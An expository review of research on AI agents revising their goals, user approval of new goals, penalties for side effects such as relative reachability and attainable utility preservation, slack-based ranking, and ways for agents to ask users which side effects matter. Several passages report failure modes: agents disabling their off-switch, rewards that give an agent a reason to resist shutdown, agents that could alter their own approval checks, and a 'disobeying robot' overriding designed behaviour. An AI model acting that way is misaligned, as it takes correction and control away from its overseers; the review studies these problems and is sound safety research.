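Software can also help engineers revise the goal model itself. *Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models* (Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that starts with a goal model, a set of known facts and a previously identified obstacle. A model checker generates example runs, some in which the obstacle makes a goal fail and some in which the obstacle is absent and the goal succeeds. A learning program then adds and deletes conditions in the goals until every goal holds in every example. The process repeats until no run with the obstacle breaks the revised goal, or until the program can find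 no further revision, in which case the engineers have to supply more facts.

The introductory example is a car that should release its handbrake within three seconds of the driver wanting to start. In the original model, pressing the accelerator raises the engine revs, which releases the brake. But turning on the air conditioning also raises the revs, so it can release the brake too. After the engineers add facts about electronic handbrakes, the program replaces the pedal with a brake button, which takes 12 edits across six goals. A second round replaces the revs with an electronic controller. The top-level goal stays the same throughout, so for the driver the changes amount to a new plan.

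Alrajeh and colleagues set six requirements for a revision:

- It is consistent with the known facts.
- The obstacle no longer guarantees that the goal fails.
- The obstacle doesn't defeat any other goal that the program has changed.
- Every refinement in the model is still complete and consistent.
- Acceptable behaviour that the obstacle didn't affect is still allowed.
- The new model is as close as possible to the old one.

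The last requirement, minimal change, is needed because a program could otherwise satisfy the other five by replacing every goal with a statement that is always true. Nothing can obstruct such a goal, and it forbids nothing. Alrajeh and colleagues measure how close a revised goal is to the original by counting each added or deleted condition as one edit.

They tested the method on goals and obstacles from the London Ambulance Service case. One goal was that a mobilized ambulance should reach the incident by a deadline, and the obstacle was a breakdown. The program offered three weaker versions, which applied the deadline only:

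- when the ambulance is mobilized and not broken down
- when the ambulance is mobilized and never breaks down
- when the ambulance doesn't break down before it arrives

Alrajeh and colleagues prefer the version that mentions only the ambulance's present condition. They reject the "never breaks down" version because it is impossible to implement, and the remaining version because it overlooks cases in which the ambulance never arrives. Their choice and the resulting changes to other goals took six edits in total.

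However, this choice doesn't deal with every breakdown. In the published failure example, the ambulance breaks down as it sets off. If it breaks down a minute later instead, the deadline already applies, so the revised goal still fails. Another round of revision that included such a run should expose this gap. Alrajeh and colleagues state that their guarantees cover only the example runs supplied, unless those runs represent everything that could happen.

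In the other test, the service orders one ambulance to go and then reassigns the incident to a second, which sets off. The original goal fails because it requires the ambulance that received the order to go. The program replaces it with a goal that some ambulance should go and changes seven other goals to match, making 18 edits in total. The printed replacement omits the original two-minute deadline, presumably by accident, since without it the goal would fail in the example it was meant to fix.

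Excusing a broken-down ambulance takes fewer edits to the engineers' model than accepting a substitute. A patient would probably consider the excuse the bigger change, because only a substitute still brings help. Minimizing edits protects the model more than it protects the people the model serves. The evidence is also limited to worked examples, with no comparison to repairs that engineers would make by hand.

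Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, define minimal change by meaning instead. If an obstacle doesn't defeat goal G, the new version G′ must still guarantee G:

G′ ⊨ G

They call G′ a deidealized version of G when G guarantees G′ instead (G ⊨ G′), so anything that satisfies the old goal also satisfies the new one. Their example is a mine whose pump may fail. The engineers add a goal that everyone leaves the mine within ten minutes if the pump fails while switched on. They weaken the goal of preventing floods to cover only times when the pump works, but they do not weaken the goal that no miner drowns.

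These definitions suggest a test for who needs to approve a revision. If only lower-level goals change, and together they still guarantee the goal that the user approved, the revision is in effect a new plan. If the approved goal itself has become weaker, someone with authority over it should agree to the change. Software can check this for goals written as formulas, but the result depends on the facts assumed in the model. In the mine, it depends on whether ten minutes is enough time to get everyone out.

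### Who may authorise a new goal

An agent that can rewrite its goals can depart from what people approved, even if every single revision looks reasonable. Costantini cites Stuart Russell's warning that an agent may learn from its surroundings and develop objectives that conflict with the principles its designers believed they had built in. She proposes that agents report new objectives to their users, and gives a rule for dropping goals that lack approval. In simplified form, the agent drops goal G if

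goal(G) ∧ (¬designer_specified(G) ∨ ¬user_approved(G))

The "or" (∨) makes this rule strict, because a goal remains only if the designer specified it and the user approved it. With "and" instead, the rule would be looser and would drop only goals that the designer did not specify and the user did not approve.

| Designer specified it? | User approved it? | Costantini's rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
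| Yes | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| Yes | No | Drop | Keep |
| No | Yes | Drop | Keep |
| No | No | Drop | Drop |

Costantini explains in prose that the agent should drop goals "not coherent with designer's intention or user's interests". This fits the strict rule, which requires a goal to match both, better than the looser rule, which requires it to match only one. But under the strict rule, an owner couldn't have a household robot feed the neighbour's cat unless the designer had provided for it. The looser rule allows this, but it also allows goals the owner never agreed to, such as sending data about her home to the manufacturer. A designer could instead require the user's approval for every goal and keep a list of goals that no user may approve.

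The printed rule also seems to contain a slip. In Costantini's notation, the agent carries out the reaction when the stated condition fails. Her rule begins with "ALWAYS", so read literally it would drop the goals that pass both tests and keep the others. Starting it with "NEVER", as she does in a neighbouring rule, gives the intended meaning.

Both versions of the rule limit what an agent can do on its own. A robot that finds a chair in its way forms the subgoal of moving the chair, and if subgoals count as goals, it must either ask about the chair or give up. Frequent requests would annoy the owner, who might start approving them without reading them. In an emergency, there may be nobody to ask. A robot that finds its owner unconscious would have to drop the goal of calling an ambulance unless the designer and the owner had both accepted it beforehand. Approving whole classes of goals in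 advance reduces these problems, but the wider the class, the less the agent learns from each approval about what its owner would accept.

The rule also treats "the user" as one person. Bobby takes orders from an owner, a partner and a friend, and user_approved(G) doesn't record which of them approved a goal, when, or on what conditions. The friend's approval would count as much as the owner's and would never expire. A usable record would need at least the approver's name, the date, and a ranking of who may overrule whom.

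Another weakness is that Costantini's agents check such rules at intervals, so an agent with a ten-minute interval could form an unapproved goal and achieve it before the next check. She also describes a test that an agent must pass immediately before each action. Designers could close this gap by using the test to block any action that serves an unapproved goal, but the agent would have to run it before every action. Neither mechanism would detect a change in the agent's understanding of a goal if the goal kept its name, the possibility that Totschnig raised.

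Finally, Costantini builds the checks into the agent's own program instead of using an outside monitor, which gives them access to the agent's goals and plans. But an agent that can modify its own program might also modify the checks or the list of approved goals, so both need protection from the agent. She also suggests that the same mechanism could produce a "disobeying robot", which refuses to do something its designers built in because it violates rules the robot has learned since. This could prevent harm when the designers were wrong, but she acknowledges that the results of learning are unpredictable and may be unreliable. It would be safer if learned rules could stop an action and refer it to a person but could not approve new goals.

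## How side effects are defined and penalised

An agent can dirty the rug while pursuing an approved goal, even if every monitor reports success. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this a negative side effect, which they define as an undesired effect of an agent's actions in addition to the intended ones. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect neutrally, as a change in the real world that may be good or bad. The best-known automatic penalties are closer to the neutral definition, because an agent can measure change without knowing what anyone likes. Many of these penalties' failures come from treating all change as harmful.

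### Why correct goals have side effects

Designers build an agent's model around its task. A self-driving car's model needs to include roads, speeds and travel times, but a designer may leave out puddles because they don't stop the car from arriving. A car following the best policy in that model drives through puddles at full speed and soaks pedestrians, even if everything in the model is correct.

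*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) separates two things that such a model lacks: the probability N(ζ, E) that a sequence of states and actions ζ causes a side effect in environment E, and the penalty for that effect, which depends on the user's tolerance.

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a side effect need not mean that the agent's objectives conflict with the user's, as with the cars that stopped for seagulls. Some side effects are unavoidable, and a user who learns this may accept the system as it is. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use a narrower definition that counts only side effects that would remain if the agent found the best possible policy for its reward function. They therefore attribute side effects to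 the reward function.

The two accounts mostly describe different repairs. The car that stopped for seagulls needed only a new fact, whereas the car that splashes pedestrians needs both puddles in its model and a reason to slow down for them.

### Seven properties that affect the choice of method

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties. The cases below are mostly theirs.

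| Property | Case | Consequence for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A self-driving car misses a construction worker's hand signals | Engineers should redesign and retest the car. A car that splashes pedestrians can adapt while in service |
| Reversibility | A broken vase stays broken, but somebody can repaint a marked wall | A penalty on irreversible change catches the vase and may miss the wall |
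| Avoidability | Every road to the destination has puddles | The agent has to trade damage against the task. If a method forbids all damage, the agent must stop |
| Frequency | A rug covers most of the floor | The agent gets many chances to learn from feedback. Rare effects give it few |
| Stochasticity | A robot scratches the wall on one slip in five | The agent should weigh damage by its probability, but eight of the ten methods surveyed assume that damage is certain |
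| Observability | The robot's states don't include the type of floor | The agent can't connect the damage with its cause |
| Exclusivity | A car stops for seagulls and never arrives | The failed task reveals the problem. Most research covers effects that leave the task unharmed |

The properties can pull in different directions. Moving an heirloom vase is fully reversible, yet its owner may consider it severe.

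### Relative reachability

Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so researchers have tried penalising impact in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

r(s, a) − β · d(s_new; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s_new is the state after the action, and s′ is a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted from doing nothing. The term d measures how much the two states differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

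An obvious choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But a robot that breaks one vase can't get back, and neither can a robot that breaks a hundred, so both receive the maximum penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

|S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from s. If the agent needs n steps and nothing is left to chance, R is γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, R is simply 1 for a reachable state and 0 for an unreachable one. The "max" means that making a state easier to reach earns nothing.

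Take the box-moving robot and its three routes, with γ = 1. Suppose that the robot can undo anything except dirt on the rug, and that the rug is clean in half of all states. After route A, the robot can never reach that half again, so d is 0.5. After routes B and C it can still reach everything, so d is 0. If β is 10 and the robot pays the penalty once, at the end, the totals are:

- **Route A:** 6 + 10 × 0.5 = 11
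- **Route B:** 8 + 0 = 8
- **Route C:** 10 + 0 = 10

The robot takes route B and moves the vase. This suits an owner whose vase is cheap, but the robot would do the same with an heirloom. Setting γ below 1 penalises reversible changes as well. With γ = 0.9, a state that was one step away and is now three steps away adds 0.9 − 0.9³ = 0.171 to the sum.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with other tasks the agent could do. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N, which need not include the correct one. Q_i(s, a) is the most total reward of type i that the agent could expect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is

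Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

To keep the units from mattering, they divide it by a scale, such as the agent's total ability if it does nothing:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary tasks, and the robot could earn 8 on one and 2 on the other after doing nothing. If it pushes the box onto the rug, these become 5 and 3. The changes add up to a penalty of 3 + 1 = 4, which is divided by a scale of 10 to give 0.4. With λ = 0.67, the push reduces the robot's reward by 0.67 × 0.4, or about 0.27.

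The penalty counts the gain of 1 as well as the loss of 3. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can do almost nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch increases its ability to do nearly every task. A penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making desirable changes.

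Auxiliary rewards can work without being carefully chosen. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and in one test environment five were enough to prevent the side effect. They attribute this to the fact that abilities tend to be gained or lost together. Breaking equipment, for example, interferes with every job that uses it.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason for minding side effects at all, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They add a reward for what the agent could still do:

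r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and V_i(s) is the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task i. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then.

Suppose there are two equally likely future tasks and γ is 0.9. Putting flowers in the vase takes two steps, and fetching the box takes three. If the robot finishes with the vase intact, the sum is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.77. If it has broken the vase, the flower task is impossible and the sum falls to about 0.36.

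This version gives the agent a reason to meddle. If a diner is about to eat some sushi, every future task that involves the sushi will soon be impossible, so the agent gains by taking it away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state and would need n′ steps for the same task. In a world without chance events, they replace γⁿ with

γ^max(n, n′)

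Once a diner has eaten the sushi, nobody can do anything with it. If the diner eats it by default, n′ is infinite, so the term is zero whatever the agent does, and the agent earns nothing for saving the sushi. In such a world, the reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so the two methods differ more in their justification than in how agents behave.

### What counts as doing nothing

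All three methods need a baseline, and each of the usual choices leads to its own kind of bad behaviour.

| Baseline | The agent compares its state with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if it had never acted | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back |
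| Stepwise inaction | The world if it had skipped only its latest action | It opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

The second failure is called offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalised until the vase is broken. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline, which prevents this by penalising each action only once, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by undoing the action later.

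But the agent gains nothing by closing the door, because it is penalised for the predicted broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to running the baseline from the start, which makes offsetting possible again.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish good and bad offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own actions. The agent should close a door it opened only as a means to its task, but it should not break a vase it was assigned to keep intact. They found no existing baseline that allowed good offsetting and prevented bad offsetting. One proposal was to keep rewarding the agent while the task stays done. They object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, because it would lose the reward.

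Doing nothing isn't always a safe default. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent compared against this default wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee while driving, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but then somebody has to write a default for every kind of job.

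### What the early experiments found

Researchers developed these methods between 2018 and 2020 in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in rooms with the sushi belt, the vase on a belt, and the box from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the unsafe behaviour as 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box, so in the first two rooms the main danger was that a penalty would cause unsafe behaviour. Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0 with the sushi. With the stepwise baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three rooms.

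Turner and colleagues used five rooms in 2019. The agent had to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling its off-switch
- rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

The full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and rescued-vase tests. The relative-reachability agent also used a different baseline and ignored gains, so these results don't show that counting states is worse than counting tasks. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with their own baseline and treatment of gains. A version of their agent that learned without a model of the room also failed the off-switch test, because it didn't look far enough ahead to see the shutdown.

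In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues added a puzzle in which an agent collects coins and may push boxes where it can't retrieve them. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start lost that reward with its first coin and then had no incentive to avoid trapping boxes. In the larger version of the puzzle, it trapped all three. The exact future-task method ran out of memory on that version, but an approximation using a neural network caused about one side effect per run instead of three.

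*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled attainable utility preservation to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to their neighbours. A single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in task performance. These are toy worlds, and the tests did not measure whether people minded the remaining side effects.

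### When penalties punish the wrong things

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste. If one reaction releases one tonne of poison and another releases three tonnes of oxygen, the controller chooses the poison. Changing the penalty per tonne doesn't help, because the oxygen always incurs the larger penalty, and a high enough penalty shuts the plant down. A similar penalty would discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

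Designers can fix this by weighting some changes more than others, for example by choosing auxiliary rewards that depend on clean air. But then they have to specify which effects matter, and a general penalty was originally attractive because it avoided the need to do so.

The penalty's weight, λ, is hard to set. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run. The agent could then do no other task, so finishing incurred the full penalty of λ and was worth 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

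A penalty based on the agent's own abilities can also miss harm to other people. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that designers need to include effects on others explicitly. A robot that can easily move a heavy box loses almost nothing by leaving it against a bedroom door, but someone inside who can't move it is trapped.

### Penalties for language-model agents

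Nobody can count the reachable states of an office's email system, so researchers have had to adapt these penalties for language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but compares actions using scores from several overseers, and adjusts the penalty's weight as results come in. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) presents its work as related to research on side effects and reversibility, but trains small models on examples of actions they must not take.

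*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. When agents were penalised for harming that team, the harm rate among favours designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The loss of helpfulness seems modest beside the drop in harm, but about a quarter of the trap favours still caused harm. The paper also tested automatic checks that showed agents the errors their earlier changes had caused. These checks seemed to help agents keep granting favours more safely, perhaps because an error report, unlike a penalty, identifies what went wrong.

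### Putting the task first, within a slack

A weighted penalty requires an exchange rate between the task and the damage, such as the number of steps a clean rug is worth. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) avoids this by ranking the task above avoiding damage. The agent first works out how well it could do the task if it ignored damage. It then looks for the least damaging policy among those that fall short of that performance by no more than a fixed amount, called the slack (δ).

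With a slack of 4 steps, the box-moving robot may take up to 10 steps, which is enough for the harmless route C. A slack of 3 rules out that route. The table is based on equal penalties for dirtying the rug and moving the vase.

| Slack | Routes allowed | Route taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | A | A |
| 2 or 3 | A, B | A, because the damage is equal and A is shorter |
| 4 or more | A, B, C | C |

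Saisubramanian and colleagues' algorithm can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all damage. It finds the best plan with every action available (6 steps), removes all actions that cause side effects, and plans again (10 steps). The slack is the difference, 4 steps. If no plan is possible without the removed actions, the damage is unavoidable, and the user has to choose a slack or change the room by taking up the rug.

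Users can probably understand a slack more easily than a weight. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of someone who wants to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. The slack is also in the same units as the task, so nobody has to convert cleaning costs into steps.

The mathematics is stricter than this description suggests. The standard method applies the limit to each decision separately, and allows action a in state s only if

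max_b Q₁(s, b) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · δ

where Q₁ is the expected total task reward and b ranges over the available actions. This guarantees that the losses never add up to more than δ. But with γ = 0.95 and a slack of 4, each decision may lose only 0.2 of a step, which is too little for any detour in this room. The robot would stay on route A. To get the result in the table, the designer has to apply the limit to whole routes. The 2024 paper cites a claim that planners can ignore the strict limit and still get useful results, though without the guarantee. It also found that methods which learn by trial and error under similar thresholds perform very poorly in most cases.

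Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the approach in simulations of box-pushing and driving past puddles. Where all damage could be avoided, doing so typically needed a slack of no more than 15% of the task's expected cost. As they increased the slack towards the minimum needed, damage tended to fall and the task's cost changed little.

Ranking has drawbacks too. The agent will use all of its slack for even a tiny improvement, so with a slack of 4 the robot walks four extra steps to spare a worn-out rug, whereas a weighted penalty would let it take the short route. The agent also never exceeds its slack, however bad the damage, so if every route within the limit injured somebody, the robot would still take one of them. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for side effects that aren't safety-critical.

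### Features the agent doesn't have

Neither penalties nor slack can protect something missing from the agent's states. If the box-moving robot's states don't record whether the rug is clean, route A makes no states unreachable, so the relative-reachability penalty is zero.

Feedback doesn't solve the problem when a robot's states leave out a feature that side effects depend on. Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of floor from a robot's states and then penalised it for pushing a box over a rug, so the same action in what looked like the same state only sometimes brought a penalty. If the penalty is 10 on the rug and 0 elsewhere, and half of the robot's pushes are on the rug, its best estimate of the penalty is 5 everywhere. That estimate discourages pushing everywhere but gives the robot no reason to go round the rug. In their tests, the missing features made learning less effective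 in both box-pushing and driving.

Adding as many features as possible creates the opposite problem. If a robot tracks every air current and speck of dust, everything it does counts as a change to the world, and a general penalty will discourage it from moving at all. Lindner and colleagues note that this gets worse as agents become better at predicting the consequences of their actions. Somebody therefore has to choose features detailed enough to show the damage but coarse enough to leave out trivial changes.

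### Reading preferences from a room

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues used the starting state of an environment as evidence of what people care about. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, their method assumes that people have usually arranged the environment to suit themselves, as they do their homes, so an agent can infer some of their preferences before it acts.

Suppose a robot enters a room and finds an intact vase in the middle of a busy walkway. If the residents didn't care about the vase, somebody would probably have knocked it over by now. With invented figures, say that it would have survived this long with a probability of 90% if they cared and 10% if they didn't. A robot that started out undecided should now be 90% confident that they care:

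0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The penalties above would be about the same for a broken vase as for a broken eggshell. A robot that infers what people want from the state of the room could distinguish the two, because people have visibly taken care of the vase but not the eggshell.

A robot can infer people's preferences from the state of a room only if it knows how the room changes. An intact vase on a high shelf is weak evidence that anyone cared about it, because it would have survived either way, and a robot that didn't know this would draw the wrong conclusion. The method also needs a list of features that people might have preferences about, so the robot can't learn that the rug matters if the rug isn't on the list. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to cause interference in changing environments, because it takes the starting state as its standard. A robot that arrived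 just before dinner might conclude that the residents wanted the food to stay on the plates.

A room also contains things nobody chose. Dirty dishes in the sink may mean the residents don't mind them, or only that they were tired last night. The robot could allow for this by treating some features as weak evidence, but it would need to know something about the residents' habits that it can't learn from a single look at the room.

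## How an agent can ask users which side effects matter

If a robot can't tell whether the dishes in the sink bother anyone, it can ask the people who live there. But questions take up their time, and a robot could change hundreds of things in an ordinary home. So designers need to know how much users mind side effects, and how an agent can learn a lot from a few questions.

### What users say about side effects

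Saisubramanian and Zilberstein ran two online surveys, one about a household robot and one about a self-driving car, and analysed 180 valid responses to each. In the surveys, the robot sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The car gave its passengers a bumpy ride by driving fast through potholes, or jerked them by braking hard at stop signs.

| Response | Household robot | Self-driving car |
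|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% | 88% for bumps, 57% for hard braking |
| Average tolerance score, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust in the system unaffected | 52% | 51% |
| Trust may fall if the side effects continue | 34% | 43% |

Most respondents would put up with a mild effect, but many seem to expect the manufacturer to fix it eventually. Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About a third of those asked about the household robot gave a tolerance score of 1 or 2, so one setting for everyone would annoy many users.

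These figures are rough. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They invited only people over 30, who are less likely to rush through a survey for the money, and discarded any response completed in under a minute. These filters probably improved the answers, but the age limit excluded younger adults. The larger problem is that the questions were hypothetical. People who said they would tolerate a wet wall might change their minds after wiping one down every evening for a month.

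Other surveys have had similar findings. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) cites a related 2021 study by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, which found that users are generally willing to give a robot more than one kind of feedback. In a survey described in University at Buffalo research news (2025), more than 300 working adults imagined relying on AI for decisions at work. They tended to forgive small mistakes, but a major one sharply reduced their trust, however competent the researchers had made the AI sound. That survey was about errors rather than side effects, but people's reactions depended on severity in both cases.

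### Choosing a single question

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes a way for an agent to choose which questions to ask. The agent first sorts the features of its surroundings into three groups. It may change free features, such as its own position, and must never change locked ones, such as a priceless vase. The rest are unknown, because nobody has told the agent whether it may change them.

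The agent then plans as if every unknown feature were locked. Zhang and colleagues find the best such plan with linear programming. The program calculates how often the agent should expect to take each action in each state, and sets this number to zero wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed. If the box-moving robot doesn't know whether it may disturb the rug or the vase, it takes route C, which has 10 steps and disturbs nothing. This is safe, but an owner who doesn't care about the rug waits four steps longer than necessary on every delivery.

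Many unknown features aren't worth asking about. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a robot has to cross a building to turn off a switch. It first plans with no unknown features locked, and its best route crosses a carpet. It then locks the carpet, plans again, and finds a box and a door that it would move or open if allowed. By repeating this, it finds that only one carpet, two boxes and one door matter, because no best route would touch the third box or the other door, whatever the user said. The robot has to plan for only five of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

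Suppose the user will answer one question, about at most k features. Zhang and colleagues choose it by regret, which is how much worse the agent does than if it had asked something else. Let F be the set of features that really are free, and let u(q, F) be the value of the agent's best safe plan after it asks question q and hears the answer. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = max_{q′, F} [u(q′, F) − u(q, F)]

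where q′ is any other question of the same size. The agent asks the question with the lowest maximum regret. This is like assuming that an opponent will see the question and then choose the facts that make it look worst.

The table shows the number of steps the box-moving robot would take if it could ask about only one feature.

| What is true | After asking about the rug | After asking about the vase |
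|---|---|---|
| Both are free | 6 | 8 |
| Only the rug is free | 6 | 10 |
| Only the vase is free | 10 | 8 |
| Both are locked | 10 | 10 |

If the robot asks about the rug, the worst case is that only the vase is free. It then takes 10 steps when asking about the vase would have let it take 8, so its regret is 2. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that only the rug is free, and its regret is 10 − 6 = 4. The robot therefore asks about the rug.

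This rule ignores how likely each case is. Asking about the rug saves four steps if the rug is free, and asking about the vase saves two steps if the vase is free. If the rug had a 10% chance of being free and the vase had an 80% chance, the average savings would be 0.4 and 1.6 steps, so asking about the vase would be better. Minimising the maximum regret makes most sense for a robot that has just arrived in a home and has no basis for estimating these probabilities.

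Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. A simpler method, which builds a question by adding one promising group of features at a time, often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

Another example included doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them again. The simpler method asked whether the robot could open a door and whether it had to close it afterwards. The minimax method asked about the door and the carpet instead, since permission to leave the door open would save the robot only one step.

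The 2018 method for choosing a question assumes that the agent already has a safe plan, like route C. The agent asks in order to find a better one. Saisubramanian and colleagues later summarised this work as if the agent asked questions only when it had no safe plan.

### When the agent has no safe plan

Now suppose that a bookcase blocks route C, and that routes A and B both begin at a closed door that the robot may not be allowed to open. The robot could avoid all side effects by standing still, but that would be useless. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, therefore require a safe plan to reach the goal as well as to leave locked and unknown features alone. Their robot asks about one feature at a time and stops in either of these situations:

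- It has permission for everything that at least one plan would change. It then follows the best plan that it knows to be safe.
- Every plan would change something that the user has locked. It then tells the user that it can't reach the goal safely.

The robot tries to reach one of these outcomes with as few questions as possible on average, so it needs to start with a probability that each feature is free. In one of the paper's examples, which has the same structure as this room, the probabilities would be 50% for the door and 60% each for the rug and the vase. It may seem natural to start with the rug or the vase, since the owner is more likely to say yes. But this takes 2.24 questions on average, while starting with the door takes

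1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

The robot always asks about the door. If the answer is no, it can stop, because both routes need the door. If the answer is yes, it asks about the rug, and in 40% of those cases it also has to ask about the vase.

Working out the best order exactly takes too long when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues give each feature a score:

score = p × (share of blocking sets that contain it) + (1 − p) × (share of plans that need it)

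Here p is the probability that the feature is free. A blocking set is a group of features that rules out every plan if all of them are locked, but not if even one is free. This room's two blocking sets are the door alone and the rug with the vase. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the rug scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door.

The score works less well when the user is likely to refuse. Suppose the probability that the user allows a change is 90% for the door and 10% each for the rug and the vase. The score still ranks the door first, and the robot needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the rug and then the vase takes only 2.09, because two refusals are enough to show that no plan is safe. A more elaborate score that accounts for the probability that a safe plan exists produces this order. In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both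 scores led to nearly the fewest possible questions, with the elaborate one slightly closer to the minimum.

A robot that stops at the first safe plan may end up with a slow one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could then use the 2018 method to look for a better plan, if the user is willing to answer more questions. Neither paper assigns a value to the user's time. If the rug has a 50% chance of being free and route C is open, asking about the rug saves an average of two steps per delivery. That saving hardly justifies interrupting the user for one delivery, but it may if the robot makes the same delivery every day.

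Saisubramanian and colleagues object that an agent should not stop when it is supposed to complete its task and keep unavoidable damage low. For example, a robot in a fully carpeted house might never deliver a box. But the owner can change her mind after hearing that the task is impossible under her rules. This would be easier if the robot also told her which of her answers had ruled out each route.

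### Learning from approvals and corrections

An agent must know that its route would dirty the rug before it can ask whether that is acceptable. Saisubramanian and colleagues study agents that lack this knowledge and start by assuming that none of their actions cause damage. Such an agent collects feedback on its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty for similar actions elsewhere, and then plans again within its slack.

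| Feedback | What the user does | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects actions that the agent picks at random | Actions are hard to judge out of context, and a rejection doesn't show how bad the damage is |
| Correction | Watches the agent and steps in with a better action | The user has to watch constantly, and the agent assumes that every other action in that situation is unacceptable |
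| Demonstration | Performs the whole task | The agent learns nothing about situations that the user doesn't enter |

In simulations of box-pushing and driving, corrections reduced damage with the least feedback. Approvals also worked well when the simulated user rejected every harmful action, but they took about 500 queries, which few households would answer. When the user rejected only severely harmful actions, the agent didn't learn to avoid mild damage. When the user rejected all harmful actions but some damage was unavoidable, the agent couldn't tell whether a small stain or a large one was worse, because it had learned that both were unacceptable.

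Demonstrations were less reliable. Wherever the user's action differed from the agent's plan, the agent assumed that its own action would have caused damage. But a person may walk to the left of a table out of habit, and a robot that learned from this would avoid the right side for no reason.

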